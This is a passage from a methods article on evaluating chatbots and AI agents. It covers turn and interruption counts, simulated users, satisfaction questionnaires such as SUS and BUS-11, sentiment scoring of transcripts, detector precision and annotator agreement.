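This research also supports counting turns across sessions. Laban's team advises people to start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong, ideally with a summary of everything they have asked for. If someone follows this advice, a log would show one abandoned conversation and one short success, although both were part of a single long task.

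### When one message starts an hour of work

Turn counts are most informative when each message leads to a similar amount of work, which isn't the case with agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked each time before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Two sessions with ten user messages each could therefore differ by hours of work.

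An alternative is to count interruptions, which show a person stepping in. New Claude Code users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The higher rate may not reflect growing dissatisfaction, because experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step (in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users). Someone who approves 30 actions one by one has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run must interrupt to change anything. The second person has a higher interruption rate but may do much less supervising.

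People interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Another 14% didn't indicate a failure, because users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

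Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise with experience, which was measured per turn and in a different group. An interruption count therefore needs a stated denominator and a success rate beside it.

An agent's questions are worth counting separately, as are the user's approvals, corrections and new instructions. A clarifying question takes the user a turn to answer, but it may prevent an hour of work in the wrong direction. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. All the Claude Code figures come from one company's study of its own product, used mostly for programming, so the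 rates may not hold for other agents.

### What simulated users can show

Testing with people is slow, so many developers have a language model play the user. Laban and colleagues did this and estimate that their 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000. The drawback is that the developer partly decides how long such conversations will be.

In ToolTurns, each of 2,620 problems starts with a vague request, such as asking when a big game is. The simulated user holds back details like the sport and the team until the agent asks. It then makes exactly two follow-up requests, and each of the three requests can take at most ten visible messages. The simulated user can also drop a request early, which counts as abandonment. Because of these rules, the counts cannot measure how many questions real people would want to ask or how soon they would lose patience.

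They can compare agents that start from the same problems under the same rules. The best of the nine, Claude Opus 4.8, met 69.6% of requests but met all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. Every agent did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request. It is unclear how much of that decline is real, because the LLM judge was given only the evidence from the current request and could mark down a correct answer that reused earlier information.

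Nubank's real customers sent a median of three messages, while its simulated customers, who were limited to eight, sent a median of six. Yet scores from simulated chats closely tracked scores from real chats across four versions of a Nubank bot. Four versions is a small sample, but the bank also tested the method in use. It chose a new language model after more than 16,000 simulated conversations, and the self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points in a live experiment with customers.

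Simulated users can also make conversations too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and shopping tasks from a benchmark that normally uses simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more of their information up front, cooperated more readily, and tended to change course quietly where people would have objected to a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Simulators like these would probably produce too few repairs and perhaps conversations that are too short, whereas Nubank's were too long, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction.

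*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable to simulators, concluding that those given detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people. The findings are compatible if a simulator can rank assistants correctly while getting the counts wrong, as Nubank's did. Exploration is harder to simulate. Jannach and colleagues note that simulated users of recommenders usually have fixed preferences, while real people may discover what they want during the conversation. If preferences are fixed, every extra turn looks like wasted effort.

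A company with an existing bot can check its simulator by running that bot against simulated users and comparing the number of user turns, repairs and hand-offs with those in last month's logs. If the numbers differ, the simulator may still help to choose between versions of the bot, but the counts should come from real conversations.

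## Asking users how satisfied they are

Users may like one bot and resent another even if both take the same time and number of turns. Asking them is the direct way to find out. Short questions get more answers, while longer questionnaires make it easier to see what people disliked and to check that their answers are consistent.

### The main instruments

| Instrument | What users rate | Score | Testing |
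|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs button | One answer, good or bad | Share of positive clicks | Usually none |
| Single rating | The whole conversation, often from 1 to 5 | Average, or share of 4s and 5s | Usually none |
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Ten statements about ease of use and learning | 0 to 100 | Extensive, mostly on ordinary software |
| BUS-11 | Eleven statements about a chatbot | Total, or fraction of the maximum | 209 people and 26 customer service chatbots |
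| SASSI | 34 statements about a speech system | Six separate averages | 214 questionnaires on eight systems |
| PARADISE survey | Eight questions about a spoken dialogue system | Sum from 8 to 40 | Wide use, little validation |
| NASA-TLX | Six aspects of workload | 0 to 100, lower meaning less workload | Extensive, mostly outside conversation |

A thumbs button takes one click and shows which answer caused trouble, but a thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, slow or too long. A single rating has the same weakness. *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)* (Hone and Graham, 2000) describes a test of an automated telephone operator in which about 60% of people rated one style of prompt excellent, compared with only 30% for another. From these ratings, a designer can tell which prompt to keep but not why people preferred it.

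SUS has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative, so the formula reverses the even ones:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd statements + sum of (5 − rating) for even statements]

Someone who gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2 scores 2.5 × (15 + 15) = 75 on the System Usability Scale. The score is not a percentage, and usability practitioners usually treat about 68 as average. UMUX-LITE is a shorter alternative with two statements, one about whether the system meets the user's requirements and one about ease of use.

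BUS-11 is specific to chatbots. Two of its 11 statements are about finding the chatbot, three are about how clear it is and whether it keeps track of context, and four are about whether it understands the user and gives accurate information in the right amount. The last two cover privacy and waiting time. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022) shortened it from 15 statements in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, using 1,292 completed questionnaires in four languages. In one table of their paper, 1 means "strongly disagree", and in another it means "strongly agree", so evaluators should state which direction they used. The same study showed that translation can change scores, since people who used the Dutch and German versions of UMUX-LITE gave lower ratings than those who used the English one.

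In PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, users fill out a satisfaction survey, and a regression then tries to predict their score. The questions cover whether the system understood the user, whether the pace was appropriate, and similar topics. One asks whether people would use the system regularly when away from their desk, which suits a telephone service better than a coding assistant. Researchers have also used versions with nine or ten questions, so totals from different studies may not be comparable. *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability* (Larsen, 2003) found that researchers mostly chose such subjective measures ad hoc and rarely validated them, and it included PARADISE in that criticism.

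NASA researchers developed NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, in the 1980s, using tasks that ranged from simple mental exercises to aircraft simulation. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The evaluator either averages the six ratings or weights them by asking people which aspect mattered more to their workload in each of 15 pairs. The score measures workload, which is closer to efficiency than to satisfaction, since someone can finish a demanding task feeling pleased. It is useful when a bot is supposed to make work less tiring.

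### When survey answers can be added together

Hone and Graham objected that adding up survey answers is justified only if all the items measure the same thing. Suppose users give one bot 5 for understanding and 2 for pace, and give another bot 2 for understanding and 5 for pace. The totals are equal, but the first bot needs to reply faster and the second needs to understand people better.

Single questions don't work well because people interpret the same wording differently. Hone and Graham recommended using several statements for each aspect of the experience and scoring each aspect separately.

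The SASSI questionnaire began as 50 statements, which people rated after using speech systems such as a phone dialler, car controls and telephone banking. Factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, left 34 statements in six groups: accuracy, likeability, cognitive demand, annoyance, speed and "habitability", which is whether users know what to say and what the system is doing. Annoyance was separate from likeability, so people may like a system and still find it repetitive.

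Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a group of statements. When the statements have a similar spread of answers, it is approximately

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Hone and Graham treated 0.70 as adequate in early research and 0.80 as the usual requirement for a widely used scale. SASSI's groups ranged from 0.91 for likeability to 0.69 for speed, which had only two statements.

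A low alpha is a reason not to add up the answers, but a high alpha does not prove that they measure the same thing. For example, a survey might have five statements about speed and five about friendliness. If the correlation is 0.7 within each group and zero between them, the average over all pairs is 0.31 and alpha is 0.82. The survey passes the usual threshold even though it measures two unrelated things. Alpha also rises with the number of statements. With an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.56 for three statements and 0.81 for ten.

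Alpha also doesn't show whether people would give the same answers next week. That requires asking them twice, as Rafikova and Voronin (2025) did with a Russian version of BUS-11 in *Evaluating Chatbot usability*. Its alpha was 0.81, and the correlation between the two rounds was 0.83. It also correlated strongly with UMUX-LITE (0.845) and weakly with a scale of general life satisfaction (0.12), which suggests that the Russian BUS-11 measures more than how contented people are.

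A questionnaire can also reliably distinguish between raters while failing to distinguish between bots. Suppose ten people rate three bots. Five of them give 5 to every statement about every bot, and the other five give 2. Cronbach's alpha is 1, the maximum, yet all three bots average 3.5. The scores differ only because some raters are more generous than others.

To check for this, an evaluator can average the answers for each bot and repeat the analysis with bots in place of people. Borsci and colleagues did so for BUS-11. Its structure roughly held, but the statistical fit was much worse, which they attributed to having only 26 chatbots. BUS-11 did distinguish between bots in another analysis, where 22 of the other 25 scored significantly differently from the reference bot. For now it is a reasonable choice for comparing customer service bots. For other kinds of bots, Borsci and colleagues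 recommend using it alongside other scales.

Work to validate SASSI has made less progress. Its creators planned to test whether its scores predict which systems people accept or choose. In 2014, Hone was still calling for a joint effort to validate the questionnaire and settle how to score it (*Usability measurement for speech systems*).

As a compromise, Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* that people who want to keep the PARADISE survey add up only the scores for questions about the part of the system they are testing. For the component that decides what the system does next, they used four of the eight questions. But they chose those four partly by their own judgement, so the compromise only reduces the arbitrariness.

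### The Apiza study and differences between raters

Individual ratings can vary widely, as they did in *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan, 2021). In the study, 30 programmers worked on tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. They could not read its documentation and had to ask Apiza, which the researchers described as an advanced AI but was actually played by six people taking turns over a messaging service. Each session lasted up to 90 minutes and ended with a nine-question version of the PARADISE survey.

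Questions about how well the user and the bot understood each other scored around 4 out of 5, while those on the pace of the conversation and the speed of replies scored about 2.8. One programmer praised the directness of the answers but found the wait annoying. Slow replies are expected when a person has to read and type, so these figures don't predict how people would rate software. Separate scores are still useful, because an average of about 3.4 would have hidden both the strength and the weakness. The understanding scores are also a poor guide to results. Only three of 14 programmers completed the third task with one of the libraries, although all of them tried.

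The programmers' average answers ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. Some of this gap probably reflects real differences, since each programmer had a different conversation and there were two libraries, but much of it may come from how people use the scale.

Such a range among 30 people implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points. If each person rates only one bot, an evaluator needs about 110 people per bot to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points at the 5% significance level. If each person rates both bots and the two ratings correlate at 0.7, about 35 people in total are enough, because a harsh rater tends to score both bots low. The 0.7 is an assumption, which a pilot can replace with a measured value.

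### Three experiments with the SOCIO chatbot

In the SOCIO experiments, Ren and colleagues had the same people draw diagrams with the chatbot and in Creately, and measured time, success and satisfaction for both. Participants completed the System Usability Scale right after using each tool. Each team's score used the median of its three members' answers to each statement, which limits the influence of one harsh member but hides disagreement.

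| Experiment | Teams | Minutes, SOCIO / Creately | Share of the ideal diagram included, SOCIO / Creately | SUS, SOCIO / Creately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 27.1 / 28.8 | 57% / 71% | 71.3 / 64.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 25.3 / 27.1 | 87% / 89% | 66.0 / 43.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 29.2 / 29.2 | 76% / 75% | 55.6 / 60.2 |

Satisfaction followed the same pattern as speed. Teams were faster and more satisfied with SOCIO in the first two experiments, but in the third they were no faster and slightly less satisfied. The 30-minute limit probably reduced the differences in time, since about 44% of teams used nearly all of it.

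Success did not follow the same pattern. In the first experiment, teams left out far more of the ideal diagram when they used SOCIO, but still gave SOCIO the higher satisfaction score. They never saw the ideal diagram, so they may not have known what was missing. Ren and colleagues calculated one of their success measures, "perceived success", from the diagrams, but an evaluator has to ask people to learn whether they think they succeeded.

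Across all three experiments combined, SOCIO's advantage on SUS was about six points (p = 0.07). Ren and colleagues estimated that they needed about 50 teams to measure satisfaction reliably, but they had 44. They also tested nine outcomes, which they calculated gives a 37% chance of at least one false positive. The satisfaction result is therefore tentative, especially as the third experiment reversed it.

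The most useful feedback came from open questions. About a quarter of participants complained that the chatbot's commands were hard to learn, and one said that the undo command reversed the last change anyone in the team had made. A developer can fix that problem, but can't tell from a SUS score of 56 what to fix. One or two open questions are worth adding to any of these instruments.

### Results with language-model bots

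Krupp and colleagues tested a website chatbot that runs on a small OpenAI language model, and it did better than the website alone on satisfaction, time and correctness. They converted UMUX-LITE answers to the SUS scale, where the chatbot scored 70.8 and the website alone 58.8. The gap is fairly large, given standard deviations of about 16 and 17 points.

Krupp and colleagues used only five of the BUS-11 statements, because the others did not fit their setting, and replaced the five-point answer scale with a seven-point one. Users rated the chatbot favourably on all five statements, but these ratings cannot be compared with BUS-11 totals from other studies. In a follow-up where people thought aloud, some complained that the chatbot was slow, although chatbot users in the main experiment had finished 36% sooner. Waiting for a reply can apparently feel slower than searching for the answer oneself.

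*Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that interviews people about a chatbot they have just used. Users' ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment the software found in their interview answers, perhaps because some users give a polite 4 and then list several complaints, or because the software misreads answers. Of the aspects the interviews covered, whether the chatbot met the user's needs correlated most strongly with the others, so it is probably the one to ask about if there is room for only one question.

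These studies are encouraging, but they don't settle how well the scales work on language-model bots. In the main test of BUS-11, participants used company chatbots from around 2021 to look up specific information. The scale has no statement about long tasks, uncertainty or whether an answer was easy to check.

### What to ask, and when

Asking users to rate each answer helps developers find the reply that caused trouble. It works less well for judging the bot as a whole, because a customer can get five acceptable answers and still not get a refund. It also produces many ratings from few people. The MSRBot study collected ratings on more than 100 tasks from only 12 people, so the analysis should not treat those ratings as independent. A rating of the whole conversation is better for comparing bots.

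Users remember the experience best right after the conversation. But someone who has just been promised a refund does not yet know whether it will arrive, and a programmer may not know whether the code works. Asking later solves this, but fewer people reply and they remember the conversation less precisely. It makes sense to ask about the experience at the end of the conversation and about the outcome a week later, with a question such as "Was the problem solved?". Evaluators should keep the two results separate, because users fairly often give high ratings to wrong answers.

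A satisfaction score is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score for the bot's previous version or for the help pages. Even then, ratings can fail to reflect large differences. Hone and Graham describe an experiment with a large sample in which people gave similar overall ratings to versions of a speech interface with perfect, intermediate and low accuracy. In another experiment, the total questionnaire score did not match users' preferences.

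It is therefore worth asking people who have tried both bots which one they prefer. Ren and colleagues asked this only after participants had used both tools, so that the question could not influence the first rating. The evaluator still needs the ratings, because the preferred bot may only be the less irritating of the two.

### People who don't answer

Most users ignore a rating button, and those who click it may differ from those who don't, a problem called response bias. If 1,000 conversations produce 100 ratings and 48 are positive, the bot's score is 48%, but the share of all users who were satisfied could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

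The logs can narrow this down because they include every user. Suppose 200 of those conversations ended with a hand-off to staff and 800 did not.

| | Conversations | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hand-off | 800 | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Hand-off | 200 | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 48 (48%) |

The raw score is 48%, because people who needed a hand-off were six times as likely to leave a rating. Weighting each group's score by its share of conversations gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. This correction works only if, within each group, the people who left a rating are similar to those who didn't. The evaluator can partly check this by comparing the number of turns and repairs in their conversations.

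Preventing the bias is better than correcting it. Inviting a random sample of users and reminding them once gives a more trustworthy result than surveying a larger number of volunteers. Reports should include the response rate. If it changes after someone moves the button or rewords the question, the old and new scores are no longer comparable.

### Novelty and changing expectations

Most of the experiments above lasted less than two hours, and many participants were using the system for the first time. New users may enjoy the novelty or struggle with an unfamiliar way of working. Hone and Graham describe an older study in which people's attitudes to an office speech system improved after they had used it. In another, a factory inspector found talking to a computer strange at first but later found it much faster.

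The evaluator should ask the same people again after a few weeks and compare each person's new answers with their earlier ones. The evaluator should include people who have stopped using the bot, because the remaining users are likely to be the satisfied ones.

Users' expectations also change. The programmers in the Apiza study were used to the virtual assistants of 2021, and Eberhart and colleagues thought they were pleasantly surprised by how intelligent the hidden human seemed. People who use language models every day would probably be less impressed by the same answers. A bot's rating can therefore fall over time even if the bot stays the same. Having a few people rate an old version alongside the new one in each round shows how much of a change in ratings comes from the users.

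## Tracking sentiment and smoothness in transcripts

Most users never rate a bot, but evaluators can still learn something from transcripts, both from the wording of messages and from how smoothly the conversation runs. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied how 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, while software detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8%.

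### Scoring each message

Three common ways to score a message's sentiment are word lists, trained classifiers and LLM judges. Counting words from a list, such as "useless" or "thanks", is cheap and easy to inspect, but it ignores context, so a list that treats "don't" as a complaint will misread "don't use recursion". A classifier trained on human-labelled examples may do badly on chat messages if those examples were, say, film reviews. An LLM judge can read the message in the context of the whole conversation, but it costs more per message.

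*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared how well these approaches detect frustrated users of a deployed bot. The LLM did best, with a 16% relative improvement in F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

The Google study shows the steps in practice:

1. Leave out the user's first message, because there is no reply yet for it to react to.
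2. Have an LLM place each later message in one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive.
3. If a message comes out negative, separate the user's own words from any pasted text and score only those words.
4. Convert the categories to numbers from −1 to 1 and average them over the conversation.
5. Compare the scores with ratings from the same users.

The third step was necessary because the LLM often mistook pasted error logs for anger. A customer service bot could make the same mistake with a pasted letter.

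The scores tended to agree with the thumbs ratings, but the comparison was weak because only 32 turns had both a rating and a non-neutral score. Two of the researchers also hand-labelled 50 turns for each of the three labels, and the software matched their final labels for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones.

The figure for neutral turns matters most because the software labeled about 27,000 of the 36,000 turns neutral. If the researchers sampled turns by the software's label, as seems likely, a quarter of those 27,000 carried some feeling, and the software would have missed nearly 7,000 such turns while finding about 2,900. Nam and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding conversations worth reading, and it is much less suitable for counting unhappy users.

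An evaluator who wants a count should first check how well the sentiment scores match ratings from a random sample of users.

### Following the trend

An average sentiment score doesn't show how a user's mood changed during a conversation. If one user's messages score −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and another's have the same scores in reverse, both average −0.25, but the first user's mood improved and the second's got worse. It helps to record the lowest and last scores as well as the average.

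Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, tracked estimated satisfaction through 378 coding conversations from two public collections. Satisfaction rarely recovered from low to high. It declined steadily in 17.1% of the conversations that branched into several lines of work.

Plotting average sentiment by turn number can be misleading. *EmoUS* (2023), which simulates users with emotions, shows a drop around the sixth turn and suggests impatience as the reason. In real logs, a similar drop could appear without anyone becoming less happy, because later turns come only from longer conversations, which more often go badly. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, versus four for neutral ones. Comparing each user's last message with their earlier ones avoids this problem.

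### Feelings about the bot and feelings about the task

A user may be upset because the bot misunderstood a request or because a favourite restaurant is full. Only the first is the bot's fault, so *EmoWOZ* (2021), a collection of conversations labelled for emotion, separates feelings by cause. *A Unified Approach to Emotion Detection and Task-Oriented Dialogue Modeling* (2024) lists the dataset's seven labels. "Satisfied" and "dissatisfied" are for feelings caused by the bot, while "excited" and "fearful" are for feelings about outside events. "Apologetic" is for users who caused the confusion themselves, and the other two labels are "abusive" and "neutral".

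To quickly test what a user's feeling is about, annotators can ask whether the user would still feel that way if the bot had replied perfectly. If so, the feeling is about the task.

Sentiment about the bot is still different from satisfaction. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators at Amazon rated whole conversations with a voice assistant. Their overall ratings correlated at 0.859 with whether users completed their goals, at −0.807 with how much friction users met, and at only 0.449 with users' apparent sentiment. These are annotators' ratings, so they don't show what the users thought, but they suggest that sentiment is a poor substitute for measuring whether users completed their goals.

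### Politeness, silence and culture

People thank bots out of habit, so a thank-you may not mean they are satisfied. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents PRAISE, software that estimates satisfaction from users' messages. In one example, the bot says the requested dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. PRAISE classed the user as satisfied, and its three main reasons all concerned thanks or acknowledgement.

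Thanks are better evidence when the user names something that worked, as in "Thanks, that fixed the build error". A bare "thanks" may only mean the conversation is over.

One message can also contain both praise and a complaint. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who calls an answer good and then asks the bot to continue from step 17, which the annotators counted as negative. Only 5 of the 443 user turns they labelled fell into more than one category, so one label per message is usually enough.

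Sentiment is harder to track when users don't reply. About a third of the Google conversations contained a single user message and so had no sentiment score. Even in longer conversations, the user's reaction to the bot's last reply is missing. Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied customers of a Chinese online shop in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021). When the system failed to understand them, about 64% supplied more information, 17% switched to a member of staff and 10% quit. Those who quit left no further messages to score, so an evaluator should record their final sentiment as missing, not neutral.

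How openly people complain also varies with language, age and workplace. Translation can hide some of this variation by changing the tone of a message. *From Chatter to Matter* (2023) used Google Translate to turn Chinese customer service chats into English before testing an emotion model on them. It is safer to have native speakers label a few hundred messages per language and measure the software's accuracy in each language. If accuracy differs, a gap in average sentiment between two countries may come from the software. Comparing each country with its own past scores is more reliable, if the software stays the same.

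### Why many flags are wrong

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are unsatisfactory. A detector flags 80 of them, along with 10% of the other 900.

| | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of unsatisfactory conversations that the detector finds, is 80%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 80 ÷ 170 = 47%. F1 combines the two:

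F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.59

The detector classifies 89% of conversations correctly, but labeling every conversation satisfactory would be correct 90% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when unsatisfactory conversations are rare.

The detector's precision also falls as the bot improves. If only 50 conversations were unsatisfactory, the same detector would flag 40 of them and 95 others, so about 30% of its flags would be correct.

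Even so, the flags are useful for choosing transcripts to read. Someone who reads the 170 flagged conversations finds 80 bad ones, compared with about 17 in a random 170. They are misleading as a count, since 17% of conversations have a flag and only 10% are unsatisfactory. If the evaluator knows the detector's error rates, it is possible to correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

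Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, the right answer. The error rates must come from a hand-labelled sample of the same kind of conversation, because they can be quite different for other kinds. Komma and colleagues trained a detector of poor conversations on ten uses of the voice assistant. Its precision was 0.78 on those uses and 0.48 on shopping questions, which were not in the training data.

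### Who supplied the reference labels

Satisfaction estimators are designed to predict the rating a user would give. Researchers test them by comparing their output with reference labels, which can come from the users or from outsiders, who read the transcripts and have to infer how satisfied the users were.

PRAISE and the coding study relied on outsiders, but Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked the users themselves in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*.

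| Estimator | Data | Source of reference labels | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAISE (Kim and colleagues) | 3,000 conversations, mostly about bookings and films | Hired annotators | F1 of 57.3, 63.2 and 63.9 out of 100 on three datasets | 54.9, 62.5 and 60.0 for the best rival |
| LLM scores (Zhang and colleagues) | 378 coding conversations | Researchers and students who reviewed a fifth of the data | Over 87% agreement | None |
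| Personalised judge (Wang and colleagues) | 6,474 replies to 90 users | The users | Correlation of 0.36, F1 of 0.37 for dissatisfied turns | 0.21 and 0.30 for the best judges without user history |

PRAISE classifies users as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied based on their messages. First, an LLM writes criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly". For each criterion, an LLM invents five example messages. The software measures how similar each real message is to the invented ones, and a simple statistical model uses these similarities to classify the user. The software keeps the criteria that improve its predictions and repeats the process.

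On the three datasets, PRAISE was right for 60% to 66% of messages, while always answering "satisfied" would have been right for 40% to 50%. PRAISE beat the best rival on the second dataset by 0.7 points, which is too small a lead to mean much with a test set of about 930 messages.

The reference labels came from Sun and colleagues, who hired 40 annotators to rate conversations from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues averaged each turn's ratings and counted any average above 3 as satisfied, so a turn with two 3s and one 4 is "satisfied". This is probably why only 32% of PRAISE's labels for one dataset are neutral, although 89% of turns in the original data had a rating of 3. Many of the non-neutral labels may depend on one annotator's opinion.

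In the coding study, the LLM DeepSeek-Reasoner scored each reply from 1 to 5. It scored replies to database questions highest (3.99) and replies about fixing configuration problems lowest (2.69). The 87% agreement shows the LLM judged transcripts much as the human reviewers did, but both had only the text to work from, and no users gave ratings. In a smaller check, students gave overall scores to 112 conversations. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, tended to give higher scores than the students.

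The May 2026 benchmark is the most convincing of the three tests, and its scores are low. The participants, all native Chinese speakers and many of them students, planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant. After each conversation they rated every reply, and 1,261 of the 8,060 replies (15.6%) received 3 or less.

The estimator is an LLM that first reads how the same user rated replies in other kinds of task and summarises what separates that user's 3s from their 4s. It then scores the new reply, and a final step adjusts the scores to match the user's usual distribution. This worked better than judging the reply without any user history. But copying the user's rating of the most similar earlier reply gave a correlation of 0.33, nearly as high as the estimator's 0.36, so much of the gain may come from knowing how generously each user rates.

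As a baseline for the F1 of 0.37, flagging every reply would score 0.27 if 15.6% of the tested replies were dissatisfying. That is about what the judges scored without user history. Wang and colleagues recommend using their benchmark to screen models before a user study, not to replace one.

### Agreement between annotators

When outside annotators supply the labels, their agreement with one another matters. The percentage of matching labels overstates that agreement when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators check 100 replies for irrelevance. Both mark the same 8 replies, each marks 5 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 82. They agree on 90% of replies, but two people who each marked 13 replies at random would also agree on most replies.

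Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.13 × 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.774, so κ = (0.90 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values above about 0.6 substantial, though this is only a convention.

On a scale from 1 to 5, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two annotators. It was 0.574 for the labels PRAISE used, after Sun and colleagues removed the results of annotators who disagreed with the rest.

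Agreement about satisfaction can be much lower. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators chose which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying, or rated the two about the same. They agreed 47.4% of the time (κ = 0.19). Two LLM judges agreed with the annotators more often, 59.0% on average (κ = 0.34). This doesn't show that the LLMs are better at judging how users feel, because the annotators weren't the users either. The LLMs called a tie in only 0.6% and 7.4% of conversation pairs, whereas the annotators did so in 22% of their ratings.

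Averaging ratings from several annotators makes them more reliable. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 sets of ratings on 200 conversations about films. The reliability of one person's satisfaction rating was 0.30, on a scale where 1 would mean that ratings depend only on the conversation. Averaging about five people's ratings raised it to 0.69. The formula for the average's reliability is the same as for Cronbach's alpha, with annotators in place of statements, and it implies that reaching 0.80 would take about ten people.

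Running one LLM judge ten times does not replace using several annotators, because all ten runs share the same biases. Müller and colleagues advise treating an LLM judge as one annotator among several. They also found that people's scores for trust, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again mostly rose and fell together, so asking a judge for 18 separate scores may give little more information than asking for a few.

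The choice of LLM and instructions also matters. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges were more accurate when they analysed the conversation before scoring it. One small model's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.64 after training on labelled examples. Current models are far stronger, but both steps are still worth testing.

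### The parts of a smooth conversation

Annotators can judge conversational smoothness more consistently than satisfaction because they can point to the places where a conversation went wrong. The guide below divides smoothness into six parts.

| Part | Mark it when | Don't mark it when |
|---|---|---|
| Response delay | A reply takes longer than a limit set in advance, such as ten seconds. Use timestamps | The user is slow to answer |
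| Repair | Either side corrects or rephrases something misunderstood | The user adds a new detail, or the bot asks for one it needs |
| Repetition | The bot repeats information or a question for no reason | The user asked it to repeat |
| Irrelevant reply | The reply does not address the user's latest message | The reply is on topic but wrong, which is a failure of accuracy |
| Excess length | The reply contains material that the user neither asked for nor needs | The user asked for detail |
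| Loss of context | The bot ignores, or asks again for, something the user has already said | The user has changed their mind |

Repetition and ignored requests seem especially damaging. In conversations with EmoUS's simulated users, about 66% of the bot's repeated actions and 65% of ignored requests led to dissatisfaction, compared with 4% of proper replies. Real users may react differently, so these figures are only suggestive.

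Models can lose context within a few turns, so annotators don't need very long transcripts to find these failures. Zhang and colleagues found 46 cases in which a model dropped an instruction from an earlier turn. This happened 2.65 turns after the instruction on average, and within four turns in 87% of cases.

Two people should first mark the same 30 or so conversations separately and calculate kappa for each part. If kappa is low for one part, they should discuss the disagreements, rewrite its rule and try again on new conversations. After that, one person can do most of the marking, but both should mark about a fifth of the conversations to check that they still agree. Amazon's annotators used a similar overlap. They should report the kappa from before any discussion, because discussion is meant to produce agreement.

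The evaluator must also decide whether annotators can see the user's next message. Seeing it helps them recognise an irrelevant reply, since the user often objects. But if the evaluator later tests whether irrelevant replies cause negative sentiment, the result will be biased, because the relevance labels will already depend on the user's reaction.

### How NC-Bench tests conversational skill

Marking transcripts shows how a bot behaved with its own users. To compare models before building a bot, developers can use a fixed set of tests. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on conversation analysis, a field that studies recordings of people talking and describes the regular patterns in their conversations. For example, when someone says "never mind", the other person normally acknowledges it and drops the subject.

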